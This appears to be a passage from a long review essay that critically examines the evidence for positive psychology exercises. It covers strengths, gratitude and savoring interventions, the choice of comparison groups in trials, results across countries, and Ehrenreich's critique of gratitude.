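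Seligman and colleagues report that zest, gratitude, hope and love are more closely tied to life satisfaction than curiosity and love of learning are. Someone whose top five strengths are scholarly will therefore spend the week practicing strengths less closely tied to life satisfaction. A designer who cared only about raising happiness scores might have told everyone to work on zest instead.

Both strengths groups in the 2005 trial had instructions to use their strengths. The group with the "identifying" exercise was to use its top five "more often", while the other group had to use one of the five in a new way every day. No group only took the questionnaire, so the trial did not quite test the claim people often cite it for, that knowing your strengths is not enough and you have to use them. It compared a vague instruction with a definite daily task. The vague instruction produced a lift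 that was gone a week later, which is plausible because people can enjoy reading that they are kind and fair without changing what they do.

### A favorable replication

Gander and colleagues repeated the trial in German, with 2,374 volunteers. They recruited mostly through an article in a women's magazine and advertised the program as training for one's strengths, without promising happiness. They turned away anyone in psychotherapy or taking psychiatric medication. They tested the three exercises that had worked best in 2005 and six others, including writing down three funny things a day. The placebo group again wrote about early memories.

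The strengths exercise did best. Over six months, that group's average on a 33-item happiness questionnaire rose from 99.0 to 107.3, while the placebo group's rose from 99.8 to 102.0. The strengths group therefore gained 6.1 points more, or about a third of a standard deviation. The three good things group was ahead of the placebo group for three months, but at six months their gains differed by only a quarter of a point. The gratitude visit group was ahead at one month and at three, so its lead lasted longer than in the original.

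These results are weaker than they look. Only 622 people, 26% of those assigned to an exercise, completed every follow-up, and 95% of them were women. The overall test of whether the ten groups changed differently over time found no significant difference. Gander and colleagues gave this little weight because nine of the ten groups were expected to improve, and they compared each exercise separately with the placebo. They used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it counts only differences in the expected direction. On the usual two-sided test, the strengths exercise still beats the placebo at one, three and six months. Three good things passes at the end of the week and at three months but not at one month, and the gratitude visit never passes. All nine exercises were also compared with the same 63 people, so if those people happened to become less happy for unrelated reasons,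 every exercise would look more effective than it was.

One group wrote down good things for two weeks instead of one, and did not end up reliably happier than the placebo group. Yet across the exercises, people who chose to carry on after their assigned week gained more than people who stopped. Gander and colleagues conclude that extra practice helps only if it is voluntary, because an assigned routine gets boring. A simpler explanation is that people carry on because the exercise is working for them, which would also explain why assigning an extra week didn't help. The two-week group had only 64 people, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it counts against the explanation that Seligman's group gave for the lasting gains in their study.

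### Replications in which everyone improved

In the Australian replication, *Web-Based Positive Psychology Interventions* (2017), Woodworth, O'Brien-Malone and colleagues used the same three exercises, the original instructions and the same placebo, writing about early memories. All four groups became happier and less depressed, but unlike in the original trial, the effects of the exercises were indistinguishable from those of the placebo.

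The trial was small, though. According to the paper that accompanied the data, *Data from, 'Web-based Positive Psychology Interventions'* (2018), 295 people enrolled after hearing about the study in the news. Of these, 147 answered at the end of the first week, 120 (about 30 per group) answered at six months, and 72 answered every time. If an exercise had a true advantage of 0.3 standard deviations, roughly what Gander and colleagues found for strengths, a simple comparison of two groups of 30 would miss it about four times in five. The Australian team's statistical model used everyone's answers from every date, so it would have missed it somewhat less often. Still, the result is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

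Other evidence on strengths is also mixed. FORRT's *Positive Psychology Progress*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2020 trial of a strengths exercise in Saudi Arabia by Basurrah and colleagues as a failure, because participants became happier and less depressed whichever exercise they did. In an Australian-led trial from 2009, Mitchell and colleagues had people pick their top three strengths from a list, tell a friend about them and use them in daily life. According to Gander and colleagues, this group did better than a placebo group on one index of well-being three months later, but not on life satisfaction, positive affect or negative affect. Bolier and colleagues reviewed 39 studies and rated only Mitchell's trial as high quality.

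The questionnaire may be part of the problem. The editors of the World Database of Happiness, a Dutch research archive, excluded the trial by Seligman and colleagues from their collection of findings because they judged that it had no valid measure of happiness. In *A replication and conceptual evaluation of commonly used positive psychology interventions*, Woodworth (2023) examined the Authentic Happiness Inventory, the questionnaire used in both the German and the Australian replication. It is meant to cover pleasure, engagement and meaning, but expert judges could not sort its items unambiguously into those three categories. Woodworth then tracked individuals through nine or ten weeks of exercises with a better-tested measure of positive and negative affect. Happiness and depression did not change significantly, and apart from a small effect of one exercise on positive affect, the exercises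 did no better than the control task. So the exercises don't seem to have a strong effect that a poor questionnaire failed to detect.

### Pleasant memories as a placebo

Writing about early memories is not an ideal placebo for a happiness exercise, because some early memories are unhappy and a volunteer on a happiness website may well guess that the task is the placebo. Outperforming this placebo shows that an exercise does something, but doesn't show the importance of special features such as the search for causes or the 24 strengths.

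Mongrain and Anselmo-Matthews (2012), in *Do Positive Psychology Exercises Work?*, dealt with this by adding a second comparison group. They tested three good things and the strengths exercise much as Seligman's group had, with an improved version of the original control task. The extra group recalled *positive* early memories, a "positive placebo" that makes people think of good things about themselves without anything specific to the two exercises.

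With both comparison groups, the possible explanations predict different results. If people feel better only because they expect to, ordinary memories, positive memories and the exercises should work about equally well, provided that people find them equally convincing. If the gain comes from dwelling on something pleasant, positive memories should work as well as the exercises, and ordinary memories should do worse. There is reason to credit the exercises' particular instructions only if the exercises work better than positive memories.

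Both the exercises and the positive memories led to lasting increases in happiness. The exercises did no better than the control task at reducing depression. Mongrain and Anselmo-Matthews conclude that brief exercises may all work by bringing to mind positive information about oneself. The result may not carry over to people who are well, because the volunteers, as Gander and colleagues point out, scored on average above the warning level for depression.

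The Australian result looks more like an effect of expectation alone, since even ordinary memories did about as well as the exercises. But without a waitlist group, we can't rule out that the volunteers recovered by themselves. Gander and colleagues object to the idea of a common factor because different exercises had different effects in their trial. For example, three funny things reduced depression more than the placebo did, but three good things did not. With about 60 people in most groups, though, some exercises will look better than others by luck. And because their placebo was ordinary memories, we can't tell from their trial whether happy memories would have done as well as the exercises.

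Defenders of the exercises can reasonably reply that recalling happy memories was never a placebo. A sugar pill is a fair placebo because nobody thinks sugar treats the disease, but many psychologists think good memories improve people's mood, and some use them as a treatment. In *Guided Recall of Positive Autobiographical Memories Increases Anticipated Pleasure and Psychological Resources*, a trial with 75 people, three group sessions of guided recall reduced symptoms of depression. Layous, Kurtz and colleagues (2021) had people reflect every week either nostalgically or in an ordinary way, and three weeks into the six-week program the nostalgic group had higher well-being. Since both groups were reflecting, the pleasantness or the longing in nostalgia must have added something. Bolier and colleagues left reminiscence exercises out of their review partly because other reviews already covered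 them. On this view, Mongrain and Anselmo-Matthews compared two effective exercises with a third effective one.

This seems right, and it supports the claim that the exercises do people some good, but it weakens a stronger claim. Seligman and colleagues had argued that, because their exercises worked without a therapist, they must contain "powerful specific ingredients". If recalling happy memories for a week works as well, the ingredient is not very specific, and the classification of strengths may be unnecessary for making people happier, even if it is useful in other ways. Someone choosing an exercise can then pick whichever one she likes.

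Layous (2021), in *Happiness Interventions*, accepts something close to this. She thinks the exercises work by redirecting people's attention, and describes a 2007 experiment in which people wrote down satisfying experiences from their week and rated how satisfying each one was. Compared with a control group, those who were also doing a happiness exercise rated their experiences as slightly more satisfying as time went on. Independent judges who read the same descriptions thought the experiences were becoming less satisfying. Layous takes this as evidence that the exercises improve how people see their lives. She expects the brighter view to lead them to try new things and so improve their lives too, though the judges in that experiment did not yet see such an improvement.

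## The gratitude trials, from a weekly list to 34 countries

If happiness exercises work by redirecting attention, as Layous thinks, they should help people who have plenty to be glad of but have stopped noticing it. Psychologists designed gratitude exercises for such people and have tried them on tens of thousands of people. In the largest trials, the exercises consistently improved mood a little, at least for a few minutes. It is much less clear whether they make people more satisfied with life.

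The research started with *Counting blessings versus burdens* (Emmons and McCullough, 2003), in which people recorded their moods, physical symptoms and overall view of their lives. In the first study, they did this once a week and were randomly assigned to also list things they were grateful for, hassles or neutral events. In another study, people wrote every day, and a group that compared themselves with others replaced the neutral-events group. Emmons and McCullough also tried gratitude lists with people who had neuromuscular diseases. Across the studies, the people who listed things they were grateful for did better on several measures of well-being, but not all. The most reliable gain was in positive affect.

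This list is simpler than the "three good things" exercise because people don't have to work out why each thing happened. It became the standard gratitude exercise, and many later researchers also copied the comparison with listing hassles.

### The trouble with hassles

Spending five minutes writing about hassles, such as a parking fine and an argument with a landlord, probably makes people feel worse than writing nothing. The difference between people who list hassles and people who list blessings therefore reflects both the hassles lowering mood and the blessings raising it, and a trial with only these two groups can't separate the two effects.

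Dang, Coles and colleagues (2025), including McCullough from the 2003 studies, could separate them in *The efficacy of seven gratitude interventions for promoting subjective well-being* because they used four comparison groups. They paid Americans on the survey platform Prolific $3.50 each to do a short task and then say how they felt. Their first study pooled four experiments with 1,155 people. Their second, preregistered study tested seven gratitude exercises with 1,579 people. In both, one comparison group wrote about five hassles from the past day, one about five events and one about five interesting events, while the fourth went straight to the questions.

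The apparent benefit of the best exercises depended heavily on the comparison:

| Comparison group | Advantage in positive affect (g) | Advantage in negative affect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about hassles | about 0.70 to 0.90 | about 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Only answered the questions | about 0.40 to 0.60 | about 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Wrote about events or interesting events | about 0.30 to 0.40 | about 0.30 to 0.40 |

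The same gratitude exercises appear to raise positive affect more than twice as much when compared with listing hassles as when compared with listing events. In both studies, people who wrote about hassles reported less positive affect than people who wrote nothing. Dang and colleagues conclude that listing hassles makes people feel worse, and they recommend against using it as a control.

Older trials fit this pattern. *Effects of gratitude intervention on mental health and well‐being among workers*, a review of workplace trials, includes one from 2009 in which people wrote about either grateful events or hassles at work, twice a week for four weeks. The gratitude group did better on stress, depression, positive and negative affect, and life satisfaction. In a 2011 trial, workers who reported good events at work did no better on any measure than workers who only answered questionnaires.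 Otsuka and colleagues (2012) had Japanese workers list either people they felt grateful to or events from the past week, and there too the groups did not differ significantly. According to *Distinct associations between gratitude, self-esteem, and optimism with subjective and psychological well-being*, positive affect and grateful feelings rose over the four weeks in both groups. Without the group that listed events, this would have looked like a success. (The 2009 workers also wrote twice as often as the others, so the comparison group may not explain the whole difference.)

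*A Mobile App–Based Gratitude Intervention's Effect on Mental Well-Being in University Students* reports that the first review of these trials, covering 12 studies, found a benefit over writing about hassles but none over other comparison tasks. Davis and colleagues later reviewed 32 samples and found that gratitude exercises raised psychological well-being more than answering questionnaires did, but did not raise gratitude more. If that is right, something other than increased gratitude made those people feel better.

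*The effects of gratitude interventions* (Diniz, Korkes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 64 trials and left out comparisons with hassles. People who did gratitude exercises scored about 7% higher on life satisfaction and about 8% lower on anxiety than the controls. But the life satisfaction figure comes from only two trials with a total of 283 people, and there was no significant difference on most scales of positive and negative affect. Diniz and colleagues rated every outcome at high risk of bias, because participants knew which exercise they were doing, many dropped out, and some researchers analyzed only those who followed the instructions.

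### Why gratitude might raise mood

The simplest explanation is hedonic adaptation. A person whose knees have worked for forty years gets no pleasure from them, and a list can remind her that walking upstairs without pain is a good thing. In mental subtraction, one of the exercises that Dang and colleagues tested, people list five things they are grateful for, pick one, and describe life without it. Imagining the loss should undo some of the adaptation. In the first study, people who did this were more satisfied with life than people who listed events or interesting events. In the preregistered study, mental subtraction had no such advantage, so the earlier result may have been due to chance.

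Gratitude may also remind people how much support they have. Someone who writes that her sister drove two hours to help her move may feel less alone with her next problem. Vannoy, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Affective Experience of Writing a Gratitude Letter*, cite a three-month study in which gratitude predicted a stronger sense of support, less stress and less depression later. That study only tracked people's answers over time, so something else, such as a kind family, could have produced both the gratitude and the support.

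The experiments by Dang and colleagues only partly support this explanation. Some people sent a text message thanking somebody, while others wrote a letter of thanks that they were told not to show anyone. Both tasks were among the best at raising positive affect. The text was the only exercise that consistently made people feel more connected to others than the comparison tasks did. The letter did not significantly raise connectedness, even compared with answering the questions alone. So feeling more connected may add to the benefit, but people can evidently feel better without it.

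Gratitude may also raise happiness by reducing envy, because someone thinking about her own good fortune spends less time comparing herself with people who have more. All seven exercises reduced envy, by 0.18 to 0.60 standard deviations, compared with only answering the questions. But people reported their envy and happiness in the same few minutes, so less envy could be a result of feeling better rather than a cause.

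### More gratitude, better mood

Dang and colleagues also looked at whether the exercises that made people most grateful made them happiest. They measured gratitude by how strongly people agreed, from 1 to 7, that they felt grateful, appreciative and thankful. For each task they took the average score and subtracted the average of the people who had no task. They called the result the task's "dosage" of gratitude. In the preregistered study, the dosages were:

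| Task | What people did | Gratitude added, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude text | Thanked someone by text message | 1.50 |
| Gratitude letter | Wrote a letter of thanks and kept it private | 1.50 |
| Mental subtraction | Listed five good things and imagined life without one | 1.05 |
| Naikan list | Listed up to three good things and asked what they had received, what they had given and what more they could do | 1.03 |
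| Gratitude list | Listed five things from the past week | 0.98 |
| Letter to God | Thanked God or another higher power in a letter | 0.65 |
| List for God | Listed things they were grateful to God for | 0.48 |
| Interesting events | Listed five interesting events | 0.24 |
| Events | Listed five events | 0.17 |
| Hassles | Listed five hassles | −0.63 |

Differences in gratitude between tasks accounted for about 90% of the differences in average positive affect in both studies, and for 80% to 85% of those in negative affect. They accounted for 57% of the differences in life satisfaction in the first study but only 16% in the second, where the relationship was too weak to distinguish from none.

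The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes from only nine or eleven averages. Averaging removes the differences between individuals, so the figure doesn't show that gratitude explains 90% of anyone's mood. People also rated "grateful" and "happy" on the same list of adjectives, and someone in a good mood is likely to agree with both. A task that improved people's mood for some other reason would therefore seem to have a high dosage of gratitude. Texting a friend, for example, is pleasant in itself, but no group in these experiments sent a friendly text without thanks, so Dang and colleagues couldn't check whether the thanks mattered or only the contact.

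Still, the dosages are useful for comparing the exercises. Those directed at God did worst, probably because only about half of the participants identified with a religion. These exercises might do much better in a congregation. The plain list, which most people would think of first, was less effective than thanking a particular person.

Half of the participants spent less than three minutes on their task. Dang and colleagues think the effects probably lasted no more than a few minutes, and they saw no clear change when they asked people about their emotions in general.

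### Twenty-eight countries, then thirty-four

By one estimate, about half of all gratitude studies come from the United States, where writing thank-you notes is a familiar custom. In *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of gratitude interventions on well-being across cultures*, Choi, Cha and colleagues (2025) pooled 145 papers, with 24,804 participants from 28 countries, to see whether the exercises work equally well elsewhere. On average, the exercises raised well-being slightly (g = 0.19, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22).

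Choi and colleagues concluded that publication bias did not explain the result. They also found larger effects in randomized trials than in other studies. This is reassuring, because if sloppy research had produced the benefit, the less careful designs would probably show larger effects. The effects were also larger when researchers measured positive affect and when they combined several kinds of gratitude exercise.

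Results differed significantly between countries, and no characteristic that Choi and colleagues tested explained the differences. A meta-analysis is poorly suited to showing whether culture is the reason, because researchers in different countries also use different exercises, questionnaires and comparison groups.

Many of the same researchers then ran *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being* (Coles, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 10,696 people in 34 countries chosen to cover a wide range of cultures. Participants did one of six gratitude practices or one of three control tasks. *Mega-study analyzes the impact of gratitude interventions* (Jones, 2026) lists the practices as the text message, the private letter, the list of five things, the Naikan list, mental subtraction and the letter to God. The control groups wrote about past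 events, wrote about recent interesting events, or only filled in the questionnaire. No group wrote about hassles, so the results are not inflated by that comparison as earlier ones were.

| Outcome | Effect of the gratitude practices (d) |
|---|---|
| Positive affect | 0.37 |
| Optimism | 0.24 |
| Negative affect | −0.22 |
| Envy | −0.16 |
| Indebtedness | 0.15 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.12 |

Positive affect changed about three times as much as life satisfaction. On a life satisfaction scale like Diener's, with a standard deviation of six points, an effect of 0.12 is about 0.7 points out of 35. This makes sense if the practices mainly improve people's mood, since a good mood can make someone's life look slightly better even when her circumstances haven't changed. In the preprint of the megastudy, Coles and colleagues called the improvements "immediate (but small)".

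Even the 0.37 comes partly from comparison with people who were given no exercise. One of the three control groups only answered questions, and Dang and colleagues had found larger effects against that kind of group than against people who wrote about events.

### What to expect in a country picked at random

Coles and colleagues also estimated that the true effect varied more between countries than between exercises. Its standard deviation (τ) was 0.10 to 0.19 between countries, depending on the outcome, and at most 0.08 between exercises.

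Suppose the effects in different countries follow a bell curve around the average. For positive affect, zero is almost two standard deviations below the average even with the largest τ (0.37 / 0.19 ≈ 1.9), so at most about one country in forty would see no gain. For life satisfaction, zero is only 1.2 standard deviations below the average even with the smallest τ (0.12 / 0.10 = 1.2), so at least one country in nine would see no gain. With the largest τ, the share would be about one in four.

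This is roughly why Coles and colleagues predict that gratitude practices would improve positive affect in a randomly selected country, but make no such prediction for the other outcomes. Life satisfaction would probably rise in most countries, but a health ministry that paid for a gratitude campaign could not be confident that it would rise in its own.

Jones reports a large effect in Mexico, a middling one in Brazil, and almost none in Norway. The effect was also small in Japan, perhaps because receiving a favor creates an obligation in Japanese culture. Vannoy and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Americans and South Koreans gained about equally from doing kind acts, but Americans gained more from gratitude, possibly because the Koreans felt more guilt and indebtedness. Obligation doesn't explain the Norwegian result well, though, since Norwegian culture is usually considered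 individualistic. Jones also reports that the effect varied with how strict a country's social norms are, how much distance people accept between themselves and the powerful, and how religious they are. Coles and colleagues examined 12 such characteristics but call that analysis exploratory, so these links still need to be tested in another study.

Paulo Boggio, one of the Brazilian co-authors, thinks social connection is central, because the text message had the largest effect and the list of five things the smallest. The text was also among the best exercises in the American experiments, although the letter to God raised gratitude less than the plain list did there. The differences between practices in the megastudy were small, so someone who prefers a private list probably loses little by keeping one.

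The megastudy has the same limit as the experiments by Dang and colleagues, because it measured people's feelings right after they wrote about how fortunate they were. Some may have reported feeling good because it seemed the natural thing to say next. Many others surely did feel better, but the megastudy can't show that a brief lift in mood leads to a happier life. In the 2005 internet trial, the gratitude visit had the largest effect of any exercise, but that effect was gone within three months.

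Dang and colleagues suggest that a series of short exercises over days or weeks might produce lasting gains if it is varied enough to keep people interested. This is plausible because varied experiences seem to slow adaptation, and Choi and colleagues found larger effects for combined exercises. An experiment as large as the megastudy could test the idea by assigning such a series in many countries and asking people how they feel a few months later.

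### When thanks feels like debt

Coles and colleagues list the rise in indebtedness among the improvements that theories of gratitude predict, since feeling indebted can lead people to return favors. But the feeling can also be unpleasant, which is awkward for an exercise meant to make people happier. A man who writes to thank his parents for paying for college, for example, may feel guilty that he hasn't called them in a month.

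Vannoy and colleagues looked for these mixed reactions in 487 people who had written a gratitude letter without sending it, in three earlier experiments. They used a clustering method, which sorts people into groups whose feelings changed in similar ways, and it produced three groups:

- **Buffered.** These people felt less bad afterward but no more joyful. They tended to be more neurotic, less grateful by temperament, and in a worse mood beforehand.
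- **Mixed Feelings.** These people felt happier and more uplifted, but also more self-conscious, and especially more indebted. They seemed to put more effort into the letter.
- **Backfired.** These people felt worse on both counts. They had started out in a better mood and were relatively grateful already.

The last group's results may mean that the letter harms people who are already happy and grateful, which would be worrying for exercises aimed at people who are well, but they may also reflect ordinary changes in mood. Anyone in an unusually good mood at the first questionnaire will probably be in a more ordinary mood at the second, whatever she does in between, and people who start out in a bad mood will tend to improve. Vannoy and colleagues analyzed only letter writers, so we can't tell how many people would have "backfired" after writing about their week. The indebtedness is better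 established, because the preregistered study by Dang and colleagues also found it, in comparison with control groups. The text and the letter, which raised gratitude the most, also raised indebtedness the most.

### Ehrenreich's objection

The journalist Barbara Ehrenreich thought the gratitude movement had a bigger problem than awkward feelings, because gratitude soothes people who have good reason to object. In "The Selfish Side of Gratitude", an essay in *The New York Times* at the end of 2015, she considered a Walmart employee whose base pay had risen from $8 to $9 an hour, and suggested that the woman would be a "chump" to feel grateful to Walmart's executives.

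Ehrenreich also complained that the popular exercises are self-absorbed, since a person who writes in a journal or thanks someone silently doesn't interact with anyone. She wanted a more vigorous gratitude toward the badly paid people who pick and deliver our food, which comfortable people would express by supporting those workers' demands for better pay and conditions.

Marsh, in *What Barbara Ehrenreich Gets Wrong about Gratitude*, replied for the Greater Good Science Center at Berkeley, which promotes gratitude research and practice. He argued that even private exercises have social benefits, because people who see how much others have contributed to their lives find it harder to think they earned everything themselves. One of his examples is a middle schooler from a well-off family who kept a gratitude journal and realized that "some kids have nothing". This is a fair reply to the charge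 of selfishness, but the boy had a lot to be grateful for, and the argument is harder to make for a low-paid worker.

Marsh agreed that gratitude is wrong in some relationships, and he did not tell the Walmart employee to be grateful to her executives. He quoted a colleague's warning that people who dwell on what they appreciate in an abusive partner, or in a boss, may stay when they should leave. But he denied that gratitude generally makes people complacent. In research by Emmons, people who did a gratitude exercise made more progress toward their goals than a comparison group, yet were no more satisfied with that progress. This is some evidence against complacency, but a worker could make progress toward running a marathon or finishing a course and still never ask for a raise.

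Marsh also distinguished gratitude from indebtedness. He thought people who feel indebted are less inclined to help others, while grateful people want to pass the good on. In the later experiments, the same exercises raised both feelings, which makes the distinction hard to maintain in practice.

A different reply is that people are not so easily fooled. In *Gratitude Is Morally Sensitive*, Yu, Zhou and Nussberger found that people felt less grateful and more uneasy, and were less likely to accept, when someone offered them help by immoral means or when the helper was an immoral person. If the Walmart employee thinks her employer is exploiting her, she may not feel grateful for the extra dollar. But the people in the study were reacting to offers of help and had not been told to look for something to appreciate, as people doing a gratitude exercise are.

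What she is grateful for also matters. For someone working full time, a dollar an hour is about $2,000 a year. She can be glad of the money, and put it on a list of good things, without thinking that she owes anyone for it. A letter of thanks to her manager would be harder to reconcile with a demand for $15 an hour.

### Does gratitude make people accept unfairness?

Researchers have tested part of Ehrenreich's claim. *The Harmful Side of Thanks* reports five studies, some experimental and some correlational, with 825 people. The studies concerned cases where someone from a more powerful group wrongs a member of a less powerful group and then helps them. Thanking that person made the wronged member less willing to protest and less likely to do so. The statistical analysis suggested this was because people who gave thanks were more forgiving and more inclined to see the existing order as fair.

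This is close to the Walmart case if you think Walmart was underpaying its employees before it gave them the raise. The British Psychological Society's summary of the research notes that the studies did not examine why people thank the powerful, and that disadvantaged people may sometimes do it to improve their position. An employee might, for example, thank her manager because she plans to ask for a promotion.

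The studies support Ehrenreich on thanking a powerful person who has done you wrong. They don't show that a weekly list of blessings has the same effect, since most lists are about friends, health and the weather. Dang and colleagues and the megastudy measured moods and attitudes, not whether people would accept unfair treatment. A direct test would have low-paid workers keep either a gratitude list or a list of events for a couple of months, then offer everyone a petition for higher pay.

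A survey couldn't replace that experiment, because even if it found that grateful workers were more likely to call their pay fair, gratitude might not be the cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) describes research in which the American workers who were most financially dependent on their supervisors were also the most likely to say they were fairly paid. The researchers' explanation is that powerless people want to believe their disadvantage is fair. Dependence could therefore make workers both more thankful and less likely to complain.

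The reduction in envy is a reason to run the experiment. Dang and colleagues measured envy with three words, "envious", "jealous" and "bitter", and counted lower scores as a benefit, which they probably were for most participants. But a worker often finds out she is underpaid by comparing herself with someone who earns more, and some bitterness about it may lead her to sign the petition.

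## Savoring: training people to enjoy what is already there

People usually write a gratitude list hours or days after the good things on it happened. Someone who writes down "lunch in the sun" at bedtime may have spent the lunch reading email. Psychologists designed savoring exercises to help people enjoy the lunch while they eat it, as well as before and afterwards.

The theory comes from two American psychologists, Fred Bryant and Joseph Veroff. In *Current Progress and Future Directions for Theory and Research on Savoring* (2021), Bryant recalls that psychologists in 1980 already accepted that bad events don't automatically make people miserable, because some people cope better than others. But they assumed that good events make people happy without effort. Bryant suspected that enjoying a good event also takes skill, one distinct from coping.

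In an early study, Bryant had young adults rate how well they could avoid bad events, cope with them, bring about good events and savor them. Ratings for coping and savoring shared only 7% of their variance, so people who thought they coped well did not necessarily think they were good at enjoying things. People who rated themselves good at savoring tended to be happier, but those who thought they could bring about good events did not. This fits Bryant's theory, but happy people probably rate themselves as good at enjoying life whatever their skills.

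### Before, during and afterwards

Savoring means deliberately paying attention to a good experience to enjoy it more. A woman who has planned a weekend at the sea can look forward to it, pay attention to the water while she is there, and remember it months later. Bryant calls these anticipation, savoring the moment and reminiscence. Looking forward to an experience can make both the experience and the memory of it more enjoyable.

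Bryant and Veroff's questionnaire covers ten strategies. The woman might tell a friend about the weekend (sharing), try to memorize the view (memory building), or get lost in swimming (absorption). She might close her eyes to feel the sun better, or remind herself that she goes home tomorrow. One of the ten, "kill-joy thinking", makes people enjoy things less. A similar questionnaire by other researchers includes fault-finding, such as thinking that the hotel next door looks much better, and distraction, such as planning Monday's meeting on the beach.

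Reducing one's own pleasure is sometimes sensible. Bryant gives the example of a tennis player who has won the first set and may lose concentration if he celebrates. East Asians are also more likely than Westerners to restrain displays of happiness, partly to avoid making others envious.

The effects of savoring can last after people stop trying to savor. In one experiment that Bryant describes, people who had learned to savor pleasant pictures rated them more pleasant than people who just looked at them did, and their brains responded more strongly. Twenty minutes later, with no instruction to savor, they still responded more to the pictures they had savored. In another study, people who used more of the strategies that increase enjoyment reported more good events over the next three months. Bryant thinks they may have noticed more of what was already happening, but savoring may also have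 led them to arrange more good events.

### A walk and a camera

On a savoring walk, people spend twenty minutes a day looking for pleasant things, such as small animals, a sunset or music. The instructions in Moving Art's *Gratitude is for the Birds* are to pause at each one, take it in, and try to work out what makes it pleasant and what the place would be like without it. Walkers are also meant to change their route every day so they don't start taking the sights for granted.

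Bryant and Veroff compared three groups who took walks for a week, according to The Week's *The simplest secret to happiness you'll ever find*. One group looked for things like sunshine, flowers and smiling pedestrians, another looked for graffiti, litter and frowning faces, and the third just walked for exercise. By the end of the week, the first group was happier than at the start, the second was less happy, and the exercisers were in between.

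The exercisers are the useful comparison because they got fresh air too. Comparing the first two groups would exaggerate the benefit, just as comparing gratitude lists with lists of hassles does. Even so, people who have spent a week looking for smiling faces can probably guess that the researchers hope they will report feeling happier.

The second exercise is mindful photography. Kurtz, a psychologist who has worked with Lyubomirsky, tested it in 2015 with 38 college students. According to EdTech Books' *Mindful Photography*, the students spent 15 minutes taking three photographs in each of four sessions, with a different subject each time: the campus, their friends, nature, and whatever they found most meaningful on campus. In the "mindful" version, students tried to take creative and beautiful pictures. Kurtz compared this with taking neutral, factual photographs and with a written gratitude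 exercise.

Students were in a better mood after taking mindful photographs than after taking neutral ones. This is a fair comparison because both tasks involve walking around with a camera. The Listener reports that mindful photography worked as well as counting blessings, and EdTech Books adds that students found it more enjoyable and engaging. But a study of 38 people would easily miss a moderate difference, so we can't conclude the two exercises are equally good.

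*Capturing Life or Missing it* suggests that taking photographs can increase enjoyment by drawing attention to the scene, but that thinking about how others will judge the pictures may cancel the benefit. That would be a problem for savoring on social media, which Yu, Sheldon and colleagues tried with 122 Taiwanese students in *Using Social Network Sites to Boost Savoring* (2020). At least three times a week, half of the students spent 20 minutes or more on something they enjoyed, paid attention to their good feelings, and then posted about them, in practice on Facebook. At the weekend they recalled the week's "little happy things". The other half had no task.

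After three weeks, the savoring group scored 2.2 points higher on positive affect than the other group, adjusted for starting scores, and four weeks later the gap was 2.8 points. More than half of the later gap came from a fall in the other group's scores. If everyone's mood was sinking during the term, savoring may have protected the students who did it, but they also knew the exercise was supposed to help. Negative affect did not differ significantly between the groups, and the savoring group's early advantage on depression had disappeared by the follow-up.

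### Twenty trials together

Chen, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of savoring interventions*, pooled 45 effect sizes from 20 randomized trials with 4,805 participants. The overall effect was g = 0.51, well above the 0.19 that Choi and colleagues found for gratitude exercises.

| Outcome or comparison | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Positive affect and well-being | 0.50 | 0.24 to 0.75 |
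| Symptoms of depression and anxiety | 0.61 | 0.31 to 0.91 |
| Negative affect | 0.33 | −0.01 to 0.68 |
| All outcomes, against passive controls (waitlist, usual care or nothing) | 0.77 | 0.28 to 1.26 |
| All outcomes, against active controls | 0.30 | 0.04 to 0.56 |

The last row is the best guide to what savoring itself adds, and 0.30 would still be a respectable effect for something people can do on the way to work. The difference between the two kinds of control group was not quite significant (p = .068), though it was in the expected direction. The figures are also a little uncertain because Chen and colleagues describe eight trials as having passive controls and 12 as having active ones, but use 11 and nine in this comparison.

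They rated four trials at low risk of bias, ten as raising some concerns and six at high risk, including the Facebook trial. The high-risk trials did not report larger effects than the others, which is mildly reassuring. A bigger limitation is that the median program lasted only 14 days, and Chen and colleagues pooled only the changes from before the program to just after it. We therefore can't tell from their 0.51 whether anyone was still happier a month later.

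Small-study bias could also explain some of the result. One correction method measures how effects shrink as trials become more precise, then extrapolates to a trial with no sampling error. It reduces the effect from 0.51 to 0.02. Chen and colleagues set this estimate aside because the method tends to overcorrect when trials disagree this much. They preferred two methods that gave 0.48 and 0.60, and concluded that publication bias is unlikely to have produced the effect. But the interval around the 0.02 estimate runs from −0.54 to 0.57, which includes both no benefit and the full 0.51, so twenty trials this varied can't show how much of the effect is due to bias.

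The true effect varied between trials with a standard deviation of about 0.48. If the effects follow a bell curve around 0.51, roughly one program in seven would do slightly worse than its comparison. Some of this variation is unsurprising because the participants included terminally ill cancer patients in Japan, Chinese men with HIV and American undergraduates who used cannabis. Chen and colleagues excluded gratitude exercises so that the category would cover only savoring, yet they included a trial of three good things with health care workers. They also did not compare healthy and ill participants, so the effect on people who are well could be larger or smaller than 0.51.

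The evidence on older people is thinner. Kloos, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gratitude and savoring interventions for older adults*, found only 11 studies, six of them randomized trials, and rated none as "perfect" in quality. The smallest had 11 participants, several had high or unclear dropout rates, and researchers often did not report how they randomized people. Most studies reported some improvement, though not on every measure.

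Two of the savoring studies are hard to interpret. In one, older people who reflected on life's lessons ended up no more satisfied than a comparison group who thought about their morning routine. The routine was supposed to be neutral, but Kloos and colleagues note that people savored that too. In the other, 111 older adults were asked to savor something for five minutes every morning and evening for a week. Only those who practiced on six or seven days became happier, and there was no control group. Three months later, 59% said they were still savoring, whereas in a study of "three good things" diaries, 80% did not plan to continue. Savoring may be easier to keep up, perhaps because it doesn't require writing anything down.

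### When trying to be happy backfires

Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003), in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating*, played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*. They chose a complex, discordant piece because they thought listeners would find it hard to tell how much they were enjoying it. One group just listened. Another tried to feel as happy as possible, a third continually moved a slider to show how happy they were, and a fourth did both. Everyone rated their happiness and mood before and after the music, and adjusted a cartoon face between a frown and a smile.

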